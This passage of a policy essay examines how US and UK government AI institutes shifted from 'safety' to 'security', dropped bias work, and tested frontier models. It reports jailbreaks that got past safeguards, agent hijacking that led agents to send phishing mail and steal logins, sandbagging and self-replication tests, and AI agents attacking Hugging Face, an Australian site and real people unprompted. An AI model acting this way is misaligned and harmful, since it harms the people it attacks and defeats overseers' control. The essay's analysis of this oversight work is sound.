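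Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of gradual change is the most disputed part of their argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI normal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 does not fit this expectation well, because OpenAI's AI did serious damage without anyone having decided to trust it with such power. The attack does support their advice to strengthen defences, although they admit that governments have invested too little in them. A government that acts on their criticism of catastrophic-risk policy without paying for resilience would leave people exposed to both present and catastrophic harms.

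### What changed in 2025

In early March 2025 NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a new research agreement. According to a Wired article reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. It also dropped work on tracing the origin of digital content and labelling AI-generated material. NIST instead asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

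Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* went further than Wired, reporting that NIST had told the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Wired described only changes to the wording of an agreement, and its narrower account is safer to rely on. Members could presumably still study fairness, but NIST no longer asked them to.

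Smith (2025) pointed out in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that the new wording resembled an executive order of January 2025. "Bias" had acquired a different meaning. Oduro uses it for a model that treats groups of people unequally, which researchers can measure by comparing what happens to each group. The administration was concerned about political slant in a model's answers, and measuring that requires someone to decide what a neutral answer would be.

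The AI Action Plan of July 2025 requires NIST to remove the terms misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework. How much the framework will change depends on how broadly NIST reads that instruction. The summary in *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) uses none of these terms, but it includes fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST could leave that passage alone if it removed only the listed terms, but it might delete fairness too if it took the instruction as an attack on the whole subject. In August 2026 the revision was unfinished and the old text was still on NIST's website.

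On the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed an order against "woke" AI in government. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order barred agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias, under which it included diversity policies and critical race theory. The order called these "an existential threat to reliable AI". EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the Action Plan targeted measures meant to stop models from producing racist and sexist content.

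### Whether catastrophe crowded out present harms

These events offer a rough test of the crowding-out claim. If concern about catastrophe was holding back work on discrimination, that work should have grown once the government lost interest in "AI safety". Instead, NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same agreement at the same time. UK AISI had dropped bias from its remit a month earlier. Supporters of the institutes can reply that both agendas lost ground together because governments cared more about growth and security. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the American institute's staff were not invited to the Paris summit.

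The reply is correct about the language but less so about the work. Lutnick kept the tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons but dropped discrimination. NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026 and restarted a group on chemical and biological security (NIST, 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists another of the six groups as "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". Despite its name, this group may not be a gain for present harms, because ExecutiveGov's description suggests that it is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models. NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest only in August, so it is too early to judge what the group will produce.

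The test is also imperfect because the government changed along with the language. Trump's officials might have cut work on discrimination even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Crowding out could still have happened under Biden, when the administration cared about both subjects and had to choose between them. The best evidence for it is Oduro's account of the altered working group, the misuse guide that omitted bias, and the shortened advice. The two-model target in Biden's memorandum, which left out discrimination, is further evidence.

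This shows that the institute gave discrimination a lower priority. Showing that work on catastrophic risk displaced it would require an example of a bias study that NIST cancelled, or staff it moved, to make room for weapons-related tests, and Oduro gives none.

Oduro makes a subtler version of the claim that does not depend on money. She writes that over about ten years, official efforts went from "ethical" AI to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and finally "secure" AI. Once officials define their job as protecting the nation, they can still work on images of child abuse, but discrimination no longer seems to count because it does not threaten the state. This fits what happened in both countries, but it does not show that people worried about extinction caused the change. A government that disliked work on discrimination could have chosen the word "security" to end that work.

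Dean Ball makes the opposite complaint, that including bias made AI safety divisive. The March agreement also gives him some support, because Trump's officials seem to have grouped "safety" with "fairness" and objected to both.

### Tests that serve both purposes

Some tests can cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. Suppose evaluators find that a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but answers if the user claims to be writing a novel. They can try the same trick with a request for a fake nude picture of a classmate or a script for defrauding pensioners. Most of the work lies in finding ways around the safeguards, which evaluators can reuse for many kinds of harm. NIST's misuse draft covered child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent alongside threats to national security. Oduro thought this strengthened the case for including discrimination,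 since such abuse is rooted in violence against women.

Discrimination itself is harder to add to these tests. A bank's model can reject too many black applicants even when everyone uses it as intended, so there is no safeguard for an attacker to get around. To detect the problem, evaluators need data on applicants and decisions, and preferably access to the bank. Oduro named two parts of NIST that could develop standards for this work, the institute and the ARIA programme, which evaluates the effects of AI systems in use. ARIA seems the better fit, because the institute's agreements give it access to developers' models but not to the banks, employers and landlords who use them.

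## The case for national-security testing without the language of existential risk

Oduro regretted that officials had switched from talking about "safe" AI to talking about "secure" AI. Others welcome the change and want governments to test whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological and chemical weapons, and to check foreign models for hidden dangers. They would leave out claims about human extinction, either because they find those claims implausible or because the tests are easier to defend without them.

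In March 2025, Brookings called for tests of "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety. It disliked the phrase "AI safety", which it thought made people imagine conscious machines with superhuman powers, and it praised Britain for having just dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

### Reasons for leaving extinction out

Threats to security have identifiable victims, and governments already have agencies to deal with them. If hackers use a model to shut down a British hospital's computers, the hospital can turn to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. Military scientists study chemical weapons, and the police investigate fraud. An evaluator who discovers a new danger of this kind knows which agency to tell, but it is much less clear who should handle a warning about human extinction.

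These agencies can also act on what they learn. If a test shows that a new model is very good at finding flaws in software that hospitals use, the developer can restrict the model while the hospitals repair the software. British officials have already used frontier models in internal exercises to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which staff then fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By contrast, a minister who hears that a model has raised the risk of extinction from 2% to 2.1% has no obvious next step, and other experts would dispute both numbers.

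A mission that both main parties accept is also more likely to survive an election. Trump's officials, for example, kept the institute's tests for cyberattacks and weapons but dropped discrimination and autonomous AI from its list of tasks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Charlie Bullock (2025) welcomed the new administration's plans for security tests and called guarding against these dangers a bipartisan priority.

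It is hard to decide which risks are "realistic". Brookings includes biological weapons, but it also cites a 2024 RAND study that found some evidence that the models of the time might help an unskilled attacker no more than the internet did. Brookings replies that more capable models could change this. That is sensible, but people who worry about loss of control also reason from what more capable models might do. Brookings could answer that terrorists have tried to make biological weapons before, so we know roughly what an attack would involve. In March 2025, there was no similar experience to show what an AI system escaping its developer's control would involve.

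### How Britain set up its institute

Within 16 months, Britain tried talking about AI testing both with and without the language of existential risk. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created a taskforce to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Tevye Markson reports in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* that it began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, that Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and that the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Sunak had given it £100 million, which he said was more than any other country was spending on AI safety.

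On 26 October he announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. In the speech, which the UK Government published, he quoted a statement by hundreds of experts that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". He said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. But he told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He thought leaders had to act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves.

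The following week he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. World leaders and AI companies agreed there to collaborate on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Sunak launched the institute on the last day, and Hogarth moved across to chair it.

The UK Government planned for the institute to test four things: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The last covered models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist human intervention, and perhaps the use of AI to build more powerful AI. In her foreword to the plan, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted I. J. Good, one of the Bletchley codebreakers: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." She hoped the institute would make the discussion less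 "speculative and philosophical" and more scientific.

### The renaming in February 2025

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its staff were scientists and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias.

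The table compares the plan of November 2023 with what Kyle and his department announced in February 2025.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Test | Test, working with the NCSC and the defence ministry's laboratory |
| Other crime | Cybercrime and disinformation | New team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse |
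| Bias and discrimination | Test | Out of the remit |
| Privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy | Test | Not among the listed subjects |
| Loss of control | Test | In Kyle's speech, but not in the press release |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Test models from any country, whether open or closed |

In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The release also ruled out a focus on bias, which the original plan had included. Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much about bias. Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start.

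Critics took the change more seriously. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI.

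Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) assured the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI. That assurance is now less reliable, because Andy Burnham's government broke up the department in July 2026. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*.

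### Whether research on loss of control continued

Kyle's speech suggested that loss of control was still part of the institute's work, although every example in the press release involved people misusing AI. He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He warned that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic", especially with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He told the Commons committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them.

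The research continued at the AI Security Institute, which lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, next to cyber misuse. Its control researchers assume that a model may be somewhat misaligned and look for ways to oversee it anyway. Under autonomy, the institute studies whether models can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to control them. These abilities closely resemble the 2023 plan's account of loss of control.

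The government also paid for outside research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the institute was supporting the Alignment Project, a consortium that would distribute up to £27 million. That is roughly $36 million, more than three times the American institute's entire annual budget. The comparison somewhat overstates British spending, because other funders may be contributing and the grants may last several years.

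Narayan was asked how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. He answered neither question. This is a problem for anyone who wants security agencies to handle the subject, because an agency that finds an AI agent misbehaving needs to know whether the incident counts as loss of control.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had also raised loss of control over AI in its annual threat update in October 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. Two months later, UK AISI reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

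Narayan brought loss of control into ordinary cybersecurity policy after several AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026. On 12 October he said that UK AISI and the NCSC would work on containing such incidents. He also proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government had only promised to consider or explore most of these measures and had put no obligation on AI developers.

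The British institute therefore kept loss of control on its agenda after dropping "safety" from its name. It is harder to know how much work the institute has done on the problem, because its list of research areas does not include the number of people working on each.

### The American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration adopted much of the same position in July 2025. One section of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is about evaluating frontier models for risks to national security. In it the White House (2025) warned that the most powerful systems might pose new dangers "in the near future", such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that since America leads in AI, the dangers of American models are a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. It made four recommendations:

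- The US institute should lead evaluations of frontier models for these risks, together with developers and expert agencies.
- It should also lead checks of adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and compare their capabilities with those of American systems.
- Federal agencies should recruit leading AI researchers so that the government can keep producing advanced evaluations.
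- The institute, security agencies and research institutions should build the necessary tests and keep them up to date.

This section of the White House's plan does not mention extinction or loss of control. But elsewhere in the plan, the White House proposed a research programme on controlling AI systems, making them robust, and explaining why a model produces a particular output. The Pentagon's research agency would lead it, with help from the US institute. Someone worried about extinction might have asked for much the same research, but the White House's stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

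Kratsios complained about "x-risk evals" the day after the plan came out. He was one of three officials who had signed the plan's introduction, along with David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, so his complaint does not show that one faction in the administration wanted to test frontier models and another did not.

Perhaps he objected only to tests inspired by fears of AI takeover, and was happy for the institute to test for weapons and cyberattacks. If so, he was consistent, and the quarrel was mostly about what to call the tests. Or the plan may have combined two views without choosing between them. Its section on an "evaluations ecosystem" is close to his own view, since it calls for NIST to develop the science of measuring AI and publish guidance so that federal agencies can test systems for their own purposes.

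His January 2026 testimony supports the second explanation. He thought then that frontier-model evaluations were overemphasised, and the security section assigns those same evaluations to the institute. He disagreed about priorities as well as wording, though less so by July 2026.

### Where loss of control belongs

Loss of control is the hardest case for people who want to test only for security threats. Spies and police officers usually look for someone with hostile intentions, and when an AI system acts outside its instructions there may be no such person. One could therefore argue that loss of control is an engineering problem for the developer.

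But security agencies also protect hospitals, power stations and government networks, which need help whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Narayan gave the example of an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website earlier in 2026 and gained access to private data. The Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records and found no evidence of wider damage, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The incident was small and had an obvious victim, and cybersecurity officials could investigate it and repair the weakness. It supports the case for security testing as much as an attack by a criminal gang would.

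Losing control of an AI system is a security threat, but it would become existential only if the system were so capable that people could never regain control. Accidents with viruses also vary in severity, from infecting one laboratory technician to starting a pandemic.

Some tests for loss of control are harder to justify as security work. Researchers worry about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. They also worry that a model might secretly plant a flaw in the next model it helps to build. Sandbagging has a clear connection to security, because a model could use it to conceal knowledge of biological weapons. A planted flaw has no victim yet, and the damage might not appear for years. A government that insisted on known victims would probably study this problem last, whereas people who fear extinction would want to study it early because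 it may be too late once there is a victim.

Brookings's version of the position seems to leave out even the easier tests. In March 2025 it listed AI systems with "independent agency" among the "science fantasy fears" that distract policymakers. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, without needing consciousness or superhuman powers. The attack makes loss of control a realistic risk by Brookings's own standard, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

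### Whether the label matters

One objection to this approach is that it only changes the words. If evaluators run the same tests, arguing about what to call them may seem pointless. Kyle and Hogarth invited this objection by saying that the work was the same as before. The AI Security Institute's stated mission, to give governments a "scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", would have suited its old name equally well.

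The choice of words could still matter if it determines whether politicians will fund the tests. The British evidence for this is weak, because the institute still had "safety" in its name and loss of control in its official plan when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. The American evidence is better, because Trump's officials removed "AI safety" from NIST's agreement with its consortium but still asked for tests of frontier models once they could describe the tests as national security.

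The new vocabulary also has a drawback. In 2023 Sunak promised to make the British institute's work available to the world. But when Kyle told it to test models from any country, he said that the government could not discuss the results publicly, though it would share them with allies. Outsiders therefore cannot check them. AI Now, a research institute that often criticises the technology industry, also feared that the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory would help bring frontier AI, with all its security flaws, into the armed forces. Kyle had described the laboratory's job as assessing models, so AI Now's concern was about where the partnership might lead.

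Other critics make nearly the opposite objection, that "security" narrows testing to misuse. This fairly describes what happened in the United States. Citing the executive order of June 2026, which is mainly about cybersecurity, the Congressional Research Service saw an "apparent shift" from AI safety, which included aligning systems with human values, to protection against external threats such as cyberattacks. Days after that order, Trump told the national security agencies that the AI they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That requirement covers the government's own systems, so it would not apply to agents like OpenAI's, which were not working for the government when they attacked Hugging Face.

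The narrowing is avoidable, because British ministers also spoke of national security but explicitly included human control. The difference seems to come from what each government wrote into the remit. Officials who want the institute to test for loss of control would do better to name and define it than to hope that "security" will cover it.

British ministers also soon dropped their modest language. By October 2026 Narayan was talking about "the age of superintelligence" and asking developers to build machines "that leave us human beings in charge".

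## What the government institutes have tested, and what they found

In July 2025, Kratsios complained about "x-risk evals," by which he meant the US institute's work. Very few of the evaluations that the American and British institutes have published test for loss of control. Most test whether a model could help someone attack computers or work with dangerous chemistry and biology, whether its safeguards hold, or how Chinese models compare with American ones.

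The table lists the main public evaluations by the danger the testers had in mind. "Misuse" covers harm that people might do with a model, and "safeguards" covers whether the model refuses to help them. The list is incomplete, especially for UK AISI, which has published more than its American counterpart.

| Published | Model | Tester | Subject | Main result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US institute and UK AISI | Biology, cyber, AI development, safeguards | Mostly close to earlier models; safeguards easy to get round | Misuse, safeguards |
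| Dec 2024 | o1 | US institute and UK AISI | Biology, cyber, AI development | Mostly close to earlier models; better at cryptography | Misuse |
| Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | US institute | General ability, security, censorship, cost | Behind American models and much easier to hijack | Foreign comparison, safeguards |
| Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | US institute | General ability, cyber, censorship | Best Chinese model so far, but behind American ones | Foreign comparison |
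| Dec 2025 | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | UK AISI | Self-replication | Success rose from under 5% to over 60% | Loss of control |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Cyber | Finished a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Misuse |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US institute | General ability, cyber, cost | About eight months behind American models | Foreign comparison |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | UK AISI | Cyber | Finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts | Misuse |
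| June 2026 | AI systems | UK AISI and Oxford | Persuasion | More persuasive than champion debaters | Misuse |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US institute | General ability, cyber, security, safeguards | Never refused to develop a software attack | Foreign comparison, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | US institute and UK AISI | Cyber | Finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Foreign comparison, misuse |
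| Oct 2026 | About 30 frontier models | Scale AI with the US institute | Chemistry | About 50% accuracy on average | Misuse, safeguards |
| Dec 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Cyber | Took over a well-defended network in every completed run | Misuse |

The types overlap. A model that can break into a company's network for a criminal might also do it without being asked, so a hacking test provides some evidence about loss of control too.

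### The joint tests of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and shared their findings with the developers. Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out two weeks after that.

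The US institute gave Sonnet 40 public cybersecurity challenges. Sonnet solved 13, one fewer than the best of the older models. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On the ones it rated "apprentice" level, Sonnet solved 36% and the best older model 29%. o1 also solved 36%, but in that test one of the older models solved 46%.

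The November and December figures are hard to reconcile. The older models in December were the three from November plus Sonnet, and none of the four had first scored above 36%. If the institutes ran the same models on the same tasks, one model gained at least ten percentage points in a month. The American scores for AI development fell. Sonnet had scored 57% at improving other AI models, where 100% is the most that people had improved them, but in December the best older model scored only 49%. The institutes had adapted the software that ran the models as agents, because the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, and this may explain some of the change. It is also a good reason not to rely on small gaps between models, which the institutes warned might fall within the margin of error.

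Only the US institute published its findings on biology. Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about research tasks roughly as well as older models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. With software for analysing biological data, it sometimes beat the experts. The software helped o1 too, especially with DNA and protein sequences. Making a biological weapon would require some of these skills, but so would developing a vaccine. Neither institute reported asking the models to plan an attack.

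Both institutes also tried to get past Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and succeeded in most cases. The British testers added some of their own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both said this was consistent with earlier research, which had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems.

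The tests of AI development are the most relevant to existential risk, because a model that is good at improving AI could hasten the arrival of a system that people cannot control. The institutes gave a milder reason for running them, that a model unable to do a task itself might help build software that could. They reported no tests of whether Sonnet or o1 would deceive its users or evade their control.

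OpenAI credited both institutes in its safety report on o1 but left out their results, so readers had to find them on the institutes' websites.

The American and British institutes also ran tests unrelated to catastrophic risk. That autumn, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. They wanted to learn how to carry out a test together, and knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

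### The American evaluations of Chinese models

The main evaluations that the US institute has published since Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 all concern Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as the AI Action Plan had directed. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

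Much of this report was about the safety of ordinary users. The testers tried agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents based on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole their users' login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

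Other parts of the work were more political. The institute found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. These results may interest a government that worries about foreign influence, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

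In September 2025 the institute found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Lutnick, the institute's boss, said of the first report that "American AI dominates". In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the institute was looking for the answers he wanted.

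The institute also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a method from educational testing, in which models play the part of students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. The institute finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds on a given task about 14 times better, so if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's ability was closest to that of GPT-5, released about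 eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. The size of the gap depends heavily on which tasks are counted. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but the institute estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of a set of hard cyber challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The institute's figure for the gap is probably more reliable than DeepSeek's, because the institute committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on them.

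CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is more relevant to catastrophic risk. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and alter it to remove its refusals. The testers made 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. They also gave it ten flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and told it to turn them into working attacks. It never refused to do this, so a criminal could get help by leaving out the malicious purpose.

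GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The testers didn't measure whether its answers were correct, so the result shows that it was willing to help but not that its help would be useful. It resisted hijacking better than expected of a Chinese model. None of the 31 public attacks the testers tried worked, although it gave way sooner than the American models when the testers tailored their attacks.

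### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

In May 2026, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. CAISI said in the announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

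By then the institute had published five substantial model evaluations: Sonnet, o1, the three early DeepSeek models (in one report), Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. If each report counts as one evaluation, the public had seen at most about one in eight. But the announcement mentioned the 40 immediately after describing what the agreements with developers allowed, so the figure may cover only evaluations under those agreements. In that case the reports on Chinese models would not count, and the public had seen about one in twenty.

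The US institute's reports on Chinese models also contain some information about American ones. To judge GLM-5.2, for example, the institute also tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company considered too powerful for general release. On developing attacks from known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%, according to a table in the report's appendix. The institute tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

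The institute has since stopped publishing its research, according to AP. But in October, Scale AI published the chemistry test that it had built with the institute. Scale told FedScoop that models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best ones about 67%. The test is about misuse, since its questions cover ordinary chemistry that could have dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein.

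### UK AISI's simulated attacks

UK AISI has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, making its tests harder as the models improved. Its best-known test is a cyber range, or practice network, called "The Last Ones". It simulates a company with about 20 computers in four connected networks. To take it over, a model has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

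UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the model was a step up from its predecessors. According to The Decoder, it was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It could use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and it was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have done better.

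A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's report that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each time, luck could account for part of the improvement on The Last Ones, but it probably doesn't explain the Cooling Tower result, since no earlier model had completed that range.

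The institute also shortened its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies capability by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster rate. The institute did not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

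In July the British and American testers used the same range on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before it was due to be available for download. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. It was much weaker at finding its own way into software. It failed to turn any of 41 flaws in Chrome's web software into an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models succeeded with about 20.

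The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These findings are useful because anyone will soon be able to download the model, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The tests also show the two institutes working together after both governments had dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names.

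The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy, with no planted route for an attacker to find. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences.

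UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* on 1 December 2026. The models had to obtain the password data of the main administrator account in a simulated company's research network, without hints from the testers. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

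A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models planned experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

The result is less dramatic than it first appears because a mistake in the network setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer computers. UK AISI had also switched off a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and no security staff were watching for intruders. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a well-protected Windows network if they are already partly inside and nobody is monitoring it. It does not show whether they could get in from outside, so the institute plans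 to test both starting points next time.

### Self-replication, persuasion and an accident

UK AISI has also tested directly for abilities that could lead to loss of control. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 put leading models' success rate on tasks related to self-replication at under 5% in 2023 and over 60% two years later. To copy itself without permission, a model would need to obtain its own weights, find and pay for a computer powerful enough to run them, and keep the copy running undetected. Testers can set each of these steps as a separate task.

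A model that scores 60% on such tasks could succeed at copying itself much less often than that, because it would have to complete all the steps in a row. If there were four steps and it had an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The tests also measure whether a model can do these things when told to, not whether it would try on its own. Still, the rise is large, and this result has the clearest connection to existential risk of any in the table, because a model that could copy itself would be much harder to switch off.

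The persuasion study is harder to classify. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at UK AISI and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Fraudsters and propagandists could use this, so the table lists the study under misuse. But a model trying to escape human control might also need to persuade someone to help it, which is why the institute studies manipulation as part of its work on autonomy.

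The strongest evidence about loss of control came from a routine cyber evaluation that wasn't testing for it. On 28 July 2026, during the evaluation, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. The testers had given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

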